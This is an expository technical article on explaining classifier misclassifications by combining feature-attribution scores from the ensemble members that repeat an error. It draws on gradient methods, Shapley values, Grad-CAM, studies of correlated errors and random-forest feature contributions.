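# Explaining classifier errors by combining feature importance across ensemble members

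## Classifier errors, feature importance and ensembles

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and all make mistakes. The people responsible for a classifier often want to know which parts of the input pushed it towards a wrong answer. Feature-importance methods address that question for a single trained model. One can extend them to an ensemble, a set of models trained or sampled for the same task, by finding the members that make the same mistake on the same input, scoring the input features for each member, and combining the scores. The hope is that the quirks of individual models cancel out and that what remains is related to the input.

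### From scores to a wrong label

Given an input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes one number per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, and outputs the class with the largest. Many classifiers also turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}},$$

which keeps the order of the classes and therefore the label.

A misclassification occurs when the predicted class $w$ differs from the true class $y$. Because $w$ has the largest logit, the margin $z_w(x) - z_y(x)$ is positive for every error. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the predicted label nor the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect the outcome. Many explanation methods nevertheless explain one logit at a time.

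"True" here means true according to the dataset. A photograph may contain two of the listed objects but be labeled with only one, and some counted errors come from this kind of ambiguity.

### Attribution for a single input

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the model's output, relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. The target class is the class $c$ whose output $f_c$ the attribution explains. The score $a_i$ is positive if the feature raised $f_c$ and negative if it lowered it.

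The method that needs the least computation is the gradient, $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output rises as feature $i$ increases slightly. It can miss important features. For example, the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ accounts for the whole rise. This flattening, known as saturation, also occurs in full-sized networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took a photograph that an image network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it, and blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. They then scaled thirty random images from black to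 full brightness and found that the output levelled off in every case, even where the final score was well below 1. Gradients are therefore no more reliable for explaining low-confidence errors than high-confidence ones.

Integrated Gradients, the remedy the same researchers proposed, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

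In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. They are also linear, so the attribution of a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The original case for the method included claims that it was the only one to satisfy certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to those claims, and prove replacements under other sets of conditions.

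Even if the attribution method is unique, a baseline must still be chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the change in output from either baseline, but the attributions differ. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets $1/2$, while with $(1,0)$, the first feature gets $0$ and the second gets $1$.

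Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Imagine the features joining the input one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The analyst must choose whether to fill in the missing features from a baseline or average over values that are plausible given the features present. When features are correlated, the two methods can give quite different scores. Exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, but TreeSHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees in polynomial time. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also differ on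 the same baseline. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output, while Shapley values split it evenly.

Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional image networks, which process a picture through layers of spatial feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, $\alpha_k^c$, and add the maps up:

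$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, which is then stretched over the image. The ReLU removes every region that counted against the class. This gives a cleaner picture of a single class, but it hides evidence against the true class, which is part of explaining an error. Anyone who wants signed scores has to leave out the ReLU.

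These methods often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So a difference between two ensemble members' attributions is evidence about the members only if both attributions used the same method, baseline and target.

### Three targets in one error

An explanation of a classifier's error can target at least three things: the wrong class it predicted, the true class, or the difference between them. For a correct prediction, the obvious target is the predicted class.

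An attribution for the wrong class shows what raised its score, while one for the true class shows what support the correct answer had and whether the model picked up the relevant object. A second paper on the same method, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), includes a photograph of a volcano that the network VGG-16 labelled "sandbar". The heatmap for "sandbar" highlights the foreground, but the one for "volcano" highlights the volcano, so the network had not overlooked it.

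A heatmap shows where the support for a class lies, but not how strong that support is, so the second heatmap doesn't show that "volcano" scored almost as high as the predicted class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered an image of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the correct label for the dog, was about $10^{-20}$, yet Grad-CAM for "boxer" still located the dog correctly.

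The third target is the margin, $z_w - z_y$. An attribution of this difference is a contrastive attribution, and it matches what people usually want to know about a mistake, which is why the model chose one class *rather than* the other. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an answer must cite a difference between the two cases. Having a beak, feathers, wings and feet is a poor explanation of why a bird is a crow and not a magpie, since magpies have them too.

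Invented numbers for the volcano photograph show how much the choice can matter. Suppose that each logit is just the sum of three contributions:

| Feature | "Sandbar" (wrong) | "Volcano" (true) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale foreground | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Sky | +2.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Dark cone | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |

An attribution for "sandbar" alone ranks the sky as the second-largest contributor to its score. But the sky raised the score for "volcano" more, so removing it increases the margin in favour of the mistake from 0.5 to 1.0. With a linear method such as Integrated Gradients, the third column always equals the first minus the second, provided both use the same baseline. The subtraction fails with rectified Grad-CAM maps because rectification has already removed the negative values from each map.

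*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the margin between pairs of classes in ResNet50, an image classifier. The method assigns importance to visual concepts extracted from a late layer, not to pixels. For beagle against English foxhound, a pair the network often confuses, several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, which it confuses less, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. Misclassification is one motivation for the method, but the experiments cover class pairs in general, not a collection of errors.

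One can also attribute the softmax probability $p_w$ in place of the logit, and this brings in a contrast without anyone having asked for it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_w = p_w(1-p_w)\Big[\nabla z_w - \sum_{s\neq w}\alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq w}e^{z_k}} .$$

The explanation contrasts the predicted class with all the others, giving more weight to those with higher predicted probabilities. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this on bird photographs for which two classes had substantial predicted probabilities. They blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM scored as favouring the second most likely class. That class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 when they explained the logit, and to 0.759 when they explained the probability.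 Again, the images were not selected for being misclassified.

When the classifier makes an error, the weights $\alpha_s$ favour the runner-up, which may not be the true class. In two of the four VGG-16 failures that Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate, the true class was not in the top five. The probability would then mostly contrast one wrong class with another. To learn why the model preferred $w$ to $y$, one has to subtract $z_y$ explicitly.

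### Importance as a rise in average loss

"Feature importance" has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with attribution because both produce a ranked list of features. Loss-based importance measures how much worse a model performs over a whole dataset when it loses access to a feature. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get further from the true labels, and the importance of feature $i$ is

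$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X_{\text{without } i}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Permutation importance, the usual method, removes a feature by shuffling its values among the examples, so that they no longer match their rows. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe, uses Shapley values to divide the model's overall performance among the features.

Such a score needs true labels and doesn't describe any particular input. It can also be misleading about errors. Suppose that snow in the background helps a classifier recognise shovels in 95 photographs but makes it mistake a sledge for a shovel in five others. Removing the snow would raise the average loss, so the score ranks snow as a useful feature and doesn't show that it caused the five errors. One could attribute the loss on a single sledge photograph to its features, but this is attribution again, with the loss as the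 chosen output.

### Ways of making an ensemble

Training a classifier involves chance, and each common way of building an ensemble exploits a different source of it.

- Random initialisation: a neural network starts from random weights and usually sees its training examples in random order. Repeating the training with new random numbers gives a new member, with the same data and architecture.
- Bagging: each member trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. A resample as large as the original leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, so the members differ in what they have seen.
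- Dropout at prediction time: dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units during training. If it stays on afterwards, each pass through the network uses a different subset and can count as a member. This is cheap, because there is only one training run, and for the same reason all the members share one set of weights.
- Random forests: these are bagged decision trees with an extra restriction. At each split a tree may choose only from a random subset of the features, which forces different trees to use different ones.

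An ensemble predicts by averaging its members' outputs or by taking a vote. Its diversity is the extent to which its members differ, either in their predictions or in the features they rely on. Members that make the same prediction may still rely on different features.

A related idea is the Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. For a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, an average loss $L$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is

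$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon \},$$

all the models that perform nearly as well as the best. An ensemble is a handful of models that somebody has actually produced. The Rashomon set is usually far too large to list, and an ensemble need not be a fair sample of it or even lie inside it. Single trees in a forest, for instance, are often much less accurate than the best available tree-based model.

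### Why this model erred, and why such models err

If a hospital's classifier misreads a scan, the hospital may want to know why that particular model gave that answer. The direct evidence is the model's own attributions and how it behaves when someone changes the scan. Other ensemble members have different weights, so what influenced their outputs is at best indirect evidence about what influenced this model's.

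The hospital may instead want to know what about the scan leads models of this kind to misread it. This question concerns all the models that the same training procedure could have produced, and a single model is only one sample of them. If the hospital retrained the model 100 times and 90 of the new models repeated the error, it would make sense to look for a common cause in the scan or the training data. If only three repeated it, the original error would be mostly an accident of one training run, and its explanation would be specific to that model. This is the reason to single out the ensemble members that repeat the error before combining their feature importances.

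Ensemble members' errors are likely to have common causes in some cases. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying on a spurious cue, such as a highway behind a car, as long as the cue goes with the label in the data. A new initialisation doesn't remove the cue, and resampling the data usually doesn't either. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists such associations in convolutional networks, including wood with nails, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks. The list is based on looking through tens of thousands of difficult images, so it is more a well-informed impression than a test.

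Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to a test, though with only one network. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 image-search results for each. It scored well on further search results and 82% on a separate test set, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps explained only one model, but the gender counts in the training images and the retraining supported a claim about any network trained on those pictures.

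An ensemble supports claims of this second kind only to the extent that its members vary. A hundred dropout passes through one network are all variations on a single training run, so if that network came to rely on hairstyle by chance, most of the passes will probably rely on it too. A hundred retrained networks can reveal such an accident, but they still share a dataset and an architecture, and they can't show whether a different architecture would have made the same mistake.

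## Scoring only the ensemble members that repeat the error

Suppose a trained classifier, the original model, assigns an input $x$ of true class $y$ to the wrong class $w$, and there is also an ensemble of $M$ members for the same task. On this input, some members will also predict $w$ and some will predict $y$. If there are more than two classes, a few may predict another class. Averaging attributions over all members mixes explanations of different predictions. The alternative is to average only over the error-repeating members, those that predict $w$, and either ignore the rest or use them as a comparison group.

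### The selection rule and two variants

1. Run every member on $x$ and record the class it predicts.
2. Let $S$ be the set of members that predict $w$, and $R$ the set that predict the true class $y$.
3. For each member $m$ in $S$, compute an attribution $a^{(m)}$ with $w$ as the target class, using the same method and baseline throughout.
4. Take the mean:

$$\bar a_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S} a^{(m)} .$$

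The scores should be reported with $|S|/M$, the share of members that repeat the error, because the same average means something different when nine in ten members repeat the error than when one in ten does.

With more than two classes, the margin $z_w - z_y$ is a safer attribution target than the logit $z_w$. Each separately trained network may shift all its logits by the same amount, which can vary with the input and differ between networks. This shift cancels in the margin but distorts attributions of a single logit.

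Membership of $S$ is all or nothing. In a two-class problem, a member that gives $w$ a probability of 0.51 counts fully and one that gives it 0.49 doesn't count at all. A softer variant weights every member by its probability for $w$:

$$\bar a_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_m p_w^{(m)}(x)\, a^{(m)}}{\sum_m p_w^{(m)}(x)} .$$

This keeps the near misses, at the price of letting in members that got the answer right.

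The other variant subtracts the mean attribution of the members that were right, $R$, from that of the members that repeated the error, $S$, giving $D = \bar a_S - \bar a_R$. Attributions in both groups must have the same target, or the subtraction compares different outputs. This group contrast compares two sets of models on one output, unlike a contrastive attribution. Using the margin as the target combines the two.

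Nobody appears to have named or tested this exact selection, so it is best regarded as a combination of published parts. The attribution methods are standard. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) is a close precedent for the averaging. It averages every member's attribution towards the class that most members predicted. When the majority is wrong, that class is $w$, and the only difference is that the average also includes the dissenting members. The idea of grouping models by the wrong answer they share comes from studies of correlated errors. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) uses feature importance to investigate a misclassification, but with a single model.

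### A borrower who repaid

In this example with invented numbers, ten credit models score a borrower who repaid the loan. Six predict default and four predict repayment. Each model outputs the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, so a positive output means that the model predicts default. The output is the sum of a base value of −0.3, which is the same for every model, and the model's attributions for three features. The numbers given for each group are means over its models.

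| Feature | Six predicting default ($S$) | Four predicting repayment ($R$) | All ten | Group contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.76 | +1.1 |
| Income | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.36 | +0.4 |
| Arrears | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Log-odds, with base value | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.20 | +1.5 |

The change of address accounts for nearly all of the error in the six members. It adds 1.2 to their average log-odds, which would otherwise be −0.4, on the side of repayment.

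The mean over all ten understates this because it mixes the two groups in proportion to their size. In general, if $O$ is the set of members that give a third answer,

$$\bar a_{\text{all}} = \frac{|S|}{M}\,\bar a_S + \frac{|R|}{M}\,\bar a_R + \frac{|O|}{M}\,\bar a_O .$$

With two classes $O$ is empty, and the score for the change of address is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76. The dilution is fairly mild here and doesn't change the order of the features. If only two of the ten members had repeated the error, with the same group means, the average over all ten would be +0.32 for the change of address, −0.52 for income and +0.10 for arrears, and the log-odds would be −0.40. Income would then have the largest score in magnitude, and the average would mostly explain why the ensemble was right about this borrower. Selection prevents this because every member of $S$ favours $w$ over $y$. If the method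 satisfies completeness and its target is the margin, the base value and the scores in $\bar a_S$ therefore always add up to a positive margin for the wrong class.

The softer variant falls in between. If each member gives its group's mean probability of default, which is 0.69 for the six and 0.33 for the four, the weighted scores are +0.93, −0.30 and +0.10. The four correct members still have 24% of the weight, so this variant does little to separate the groups when most members give probabilities near 0.5. It would separate them much better if the four had given default a probability near zero.

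Comparing the two groups shows that the six got it wrong partly because they gave too little weight to the borrower's income. Income counted against default in both groups, so a list of the features that pushed the six towards their error would leave it out. But it counted against default much less in the six than in the four, which accounts for 0.4 of the 1.5 difference between the groups. The change of address accounts for the other 1.1.

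However, the contrast $D$ gives a score of zero to any feature that contributes equally to the wrong class in every member, no matter how large that contribution is. If arrears in the example instead contributed +1.0 in all ten members and the base value were −1.2, every prediction would stay the same, and arrears would still score zero in the contrast. But removing the arrears would now lower the six members' average from +0.8 to −0.2 and correct their average prediction.

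One can put this more exactly. If the attributions vary across retrained members according to a joint normal distribution, and $z$ is a member's log-odds, then the expected contrast for feature $i$ is

$$D_i = (\bar z_S - \bar z_R)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} .$$

So the contrast divides the gap between the groups according to how much each feature's attribution changes with the prediction from one member to another. It explains why some members escaped the error. The average $\bar a_S$ shows what supported the error in the members that made it, and in the altered example it would put arrears second, at +1.0.

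### How often models share a wrong answer

The procedure is useful only if $S$ usually has a reasonable number of members. Two older papers allow a rough estimate of that number for retrained copies of one architecture. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate random parts of a training set and found that the share of test inputs on which the two agreed was roughly equal to the accuracy of either one. This held for image networks, kernel methods and decision trees. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports the same pattern for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. It also proves that agreement equals accuracy on average when the ensemble is well calibrated, with probabilities that are neither too confident nor too cautious.

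From this we can work out how often ensemble members repeat an error. Two models agree when both are right or both give the same wrong answer. The first model is right when both are right or only the first is. If these two totals are equal, then both models give the same wrong answer as often as only the first is right, and by symmetry as often as only the second is right. So when one model errs, another member repeats the error about as often as it gets the answer right. With two classes, these are the only possibilities, so each happens about half the time. The six-in-ten split in the loan example is therefore not unusual. But the estimate is an average over errors, and a particular error may recur in every retrained model or in none.

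With more classes, members that are both wrong can also predict different classes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often pairs of networks predicted the same wrong class and how often they predicted different wrong classes. They tested three architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dividing the first rate by the sum of the two shows that networks that started from different random weights chose the same wrong class in 47% to 60% of their joint errors.

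Most recent measurements come from language models answering multiple-choice questions. These models are separate products from different companies, not retrained copies of one model, so they form a looser kind of ensemble. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions.

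| Study | Models compared | Same wrong answer among models that err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepburn and colleagues | Image networks, different starting weights | 47–60% | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues | Language models, HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | Language models, Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Language models, Colombian law | 87% | 33% |

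The first three rows are averages over pairs of models. The 87% is an average over the models that failed each question, so it isn't strictly comparable, but all four figures are far above the random rate. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs share more of their errors when they come from the same company or have the same architecture, and that more accurate models share more of their errors even after allowing for company and architecture. More accurate ensemble members may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

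A high rate can have two quite different causes. One wrong option may be so tempting that it attracts almost every model, or two models may have something in common that the others lack. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separated these for 38 language models. For each pair they took all the answers where at least one of the two was wrong, and computed the share $A$ in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated the share $A_{\text{exp}}$ to expect from how often each of the two erred and how strongly each question drew the other 36 models to a single wrong answer. The corrected rate is

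$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}} ,$$

which is zero when a pair agrees no more than the questions themselves would lead one to expect. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike, as judged by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's, and 0.086 for the least alike.

Subtracting the input's pull toward the error would be a mistake for someone who wants to know what in an input misleads models of this kind, because that pull is what they want to explain. The excess measured by $\kappa$ means that some members of $S$ are there because they resemble each other, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. In an extreme case from Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

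Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the content. Language models often favour an answer option because of its position, so two models with the same preference will share wrong answers to questions that they misread in different ways. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this when comparing GPT-4.1 with several Claude models by shuffling the answers while preserving how often each model chose each wrong option. One comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

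### When few members repeat the error, or all of them do

If $S$ has only one or two members, averaging removes little or none of the variation between members. When a feature's attribution varies between members with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{|S|}$, which is still $\sigma$ for a single member. A small $S$ in a large ensemble suggests that the error is an accident of one training run, in which case it is better to examine the original model's own attribution.

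A small $S$ shows even less when the ensemble is also small. If one member in ten repeats an error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all retrained models that would repeat it runs from 0.3% to 45%. For six in ten, it runs from 26% to 88%. The count should leave out the original model, which is being studied because it answered $w$. If no other member in an ensemble of ten repeats the error, including the original would change the count from zero in nine to one in ten.

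Black and colleagues built a test of this sort into their ensembles. The ensemble abstains if the split between the two most popular answers could easily have come from tossing a fair coin. At the usual 5% level, ten members have to split at least nine to one for the ensemble to give an answer. The loan example's six to four has a p-value of 0.75, so their ensemble would have abstained. Five members are never enough, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, and their five-member ensembles abstained on every input. The borrower's scores are still valid after an abstention, since they describe six actual models, but ten members are too few to support the claim that most retrained models would make this mistake.

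At the other extreme, every member repeats the error. Then $\bar a_S$ is the mean over all members, $R$ is empty, and no group contrast remains. This is not rare. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) tested variants of the image network ResNet-18 on the ImageNet validation photographs. Every variant misclassified the same 14.3% of the images, and some but not all variants misclassified another 37.5%. So all the variants misclassified more than a quarter of the images that at least one got wrong, though not necessarily as the same wrong class. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), each of twelve language models answered the same questions several times with the options in a different order. If we treat the repetitions as members, $S$ was the whole ensemble for 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions, depending on the model.

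How often members split also depends heavily on the data. Black and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random seed. The share of test cases on which at least two networks disagreed was 57% in a small German credit dataset, but only 4% to 10% in six others. These figures cover all predictions, not only errors, but they suggest that for some datasets there will often be no dissenting members to form a comparison group.

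When the members are unanimous, the first thing to check is the label. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which all four models in a panel gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In two of them, the answer was correct, but the marking scheme had failed to recognise it because of its format. Among the questions that all or nearly all of their 15 models got wrong, Manrique and colleagues found one with a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". Another question depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. Scores for the features that were present could not have revealed that this omission caused the error.

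If the label holds up, the contrast has to come from elsewhere. Each member still has a contrastive attribution for $w$ against $y$. A different architecture may also produce some members that get the input right, and people can serve as a comparison. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every one of its models misclassified. None of 100,000 random reshufflings of the errors came close to that number, so the overlap wasn't chance. But it could have come from ambiguous images, training biases or the models' shared data and architectures, so the researchers turned to dermatologists' assessments of the same images to distinguish these explanations.

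### When the original model is not a member

Often the model that made the error is already in use before the ensemble is built. The average $\bar a_S$ then contains nothing from the original model and describes how other models reach the same answer. The obvious check is to compare it with the original model's own attribution. If the two are similar, the original model's explanation is typical of models that make this mistake. If they differ, the average shouldn't be presented as the reason for the original error.

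Another option is to make ensemble members from the original model. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly added random noise to the weights or biases of one layer of a trained credit model and treated the resulting variants as an ensemble. This needs no further training, and they limited the noise so that test accuracy dropped by no more than one percentage point. On one dataset, using 20 variants per model raised the overlap between different models' five most important features from about 0.62 to 0.74. The researchers measured this for predictions in general and didn't select errors or check whether the variants repeated them.

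Variants this close to the original model are likely to repeat its error because they are nearly the same model. Hepburn and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested networks with different starting weights and networks from the same "basin", a region of weight space where moving in a straight line from one network to another doesn't raise the loss. For the two convolutional architectures, pairs from the same basin made the same mistake on about 20% of test images, compared with 11% for pairs with different starting weights. An ensemble of near copies therefore tends to have a large $S$, but, as with dropout passes through one network, the size of $S$ is weak evidence of whether a freshly trained model would err.

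### Same answer, same reason?

The main objection to the whole procedure is that members are selected by what they output, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. Black and colleagues prove that for almost any two-class model there is another with identical predictions and unrelated gradients nearly everywhere. The loan example can show what this does to the average. Suppose that the six members that predicted default are really of two types:

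| Feature | Four members | Two members | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | +1.8 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Income | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Arrears | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Log-odds, with base value | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The means are the same as in the original example. If the bank's own model is of the second type, the procedure attributes the error to the change of address, which had no influence on that model.

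The strength of the objection depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. With two classes, any two models that err on the same input must give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is no evidence of a common reason. With a thousand classes, or with free-form answers, such agreement is much harder to explain without one. On one of the panel problems in *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol where the expected answer was 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. The models are unlikely to have reached that figure by unrelated routes, and *LLMs as a Jury* concludes that in each of the four genuine cases they failed for the same reason. But a person could read and compare those models' written answers. An image network that labels a beagle as an English foxhound produces no written answer to compare, and the two breeds look alike in several respects, so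 different ensemble members could well be relying on different similarities.

Repairing the procedure by keeping only the members of $S$ whose attributions resemble the original model's would be circular, because their mean will resemble the original attribution whether or not that attribution is any good. It is more honest to keep all of $S$ and report how far the original model's scores are from the mean and how far the members' scores are from each other. To test whether a feature made the original model err, one can change that feature and see if the original model's prediction changes.

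The objection is therefore strong against using $\bar a_S$ to explain one particular model. It is weaker when the aim is to learn what misleads models of this kind, because the two types of member show that the application can look like a default in more than one way. A single mean is a poor way to report this, but selecting both types was still right for that aim.

### Many errors of the same kind

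A developer usually has more than one error to explain. If a classifier has mistaken class $y$ for class $w$ on $n$ inputs, one can find the error-repeating members $S_j$ for each input $x_j$, compute their mean attribution, and average again:

$$\bar a_{y \to w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar a_{S_j}(x_j) .$$

Averaging the attributions within each error first, and then across errors, gives every error the same weight, provided at least one member repeats it. Pooling all the attributions and taking a single mean would give more weight to errors that many members repeat. If nine members repeated one error and one member repeated another, the first error would receive 90% of the weight. Pooling makes sense for finding what typically misleads such models, while equal weights make sense for describing the errors the original model made.

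The second average also needs features that mean the same thing in every input, as the columns of a table do. A pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so for images one would have to average over something like the visual concepts that Visser and colleagues scored in ResNet50. Even in a table, a feature can push towards the error in one case and against it in another, depending on its value, and the two effects will cancel in the average.

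The extra work is worthwhile because developers act on such explanations. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* examines a company that a bankruptcy model had misclassified. The growth rate of the company's total assets accounted for more than half of the total importance, and the paper suggests that more data on asset growth might improve the model. One company and one model are limited evidence for that suggestion. Spending money on new data would be easier to justify if the same feature had the highest average importance across fifty such errors, each repeated by most members of a retrained ensemble.

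## Random forests and the trees that voted for the wrong class

A random forest is a single classifier made up of many trees. When it makes an error, the trees that voted for the wrong class are part of the model that erred, so their feature importance scores are direct evidence about the error, unlike those of a separately trained ensemble. Trees are also simple enough to trace each vote to the splits that produced it.

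### Following one input down a tree

*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) adapts a technique for forests that predict numbers to classification. For each node of a tree, let $Y$ be the share of the training examples reaching it that belong to the class of interest. When an input moves from a parent node to a child node, the method credits the change in that share, $Y_{\text{child}} - Y_{\text{parent}}$, to the feature that the parent splits on. A feature's contribution in one tree is the sum of these changes over every split on that feature along the input's path. Its contribution in the forest is the mean over all the trees.

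A hypothetical tree learned from 100 loans, 40 of which ended in default. A borrower has recently moved and has a fairly high income.

| Node on the borrower's path | Loans | Defaults | Share | Credited change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | |
| Moved in the past year | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | Change of address: +0.30 |
| Moved, higher income | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | Income: −0.10 |

The root share plus the contributions equals the share in the leaf: 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.60. This works for any path because the shares in between cancel. Most loans in the leaf ended in default, so the tree votes for default. If the borrower in fact repaid, the vote is wrong, and the change of address accounts for the error.

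Palczewska and colleagues examined an error their random forest made on the iris dataset, which gives petal and sepal measurements for three species. The forest classified flower 120, a virginica, as versicolour with 88% of the votes. It classified flower 150, also a virginica, correctly with 86%, so the vote shares could not distinguish the wrong prediction from the right one. Petal length and petal width usually contribute between 0.25 and 0.35 each, and for flower 150 they contributed 0.259 and 0.339. For flower 120, petal length contributed only 0.053 and petal width 0.448, so the error came almost entirely from petal width. They suggest treating such unusual patterns as a warning, though a single flower can't show how often the warning would be right.

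A known defect of the method is that the credit depends on the order of the splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrate this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that score patients for a disease. The first gives 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the root value is 20. The tree splits on fever first, which raises the value to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The second tree gives the same scores plus 10 for anyone with a cough, and it splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the value goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in the second tree, but its contribution falls from 40 to 25. Its Shapley value, which averages over both orders, rises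 from 30 to 35.

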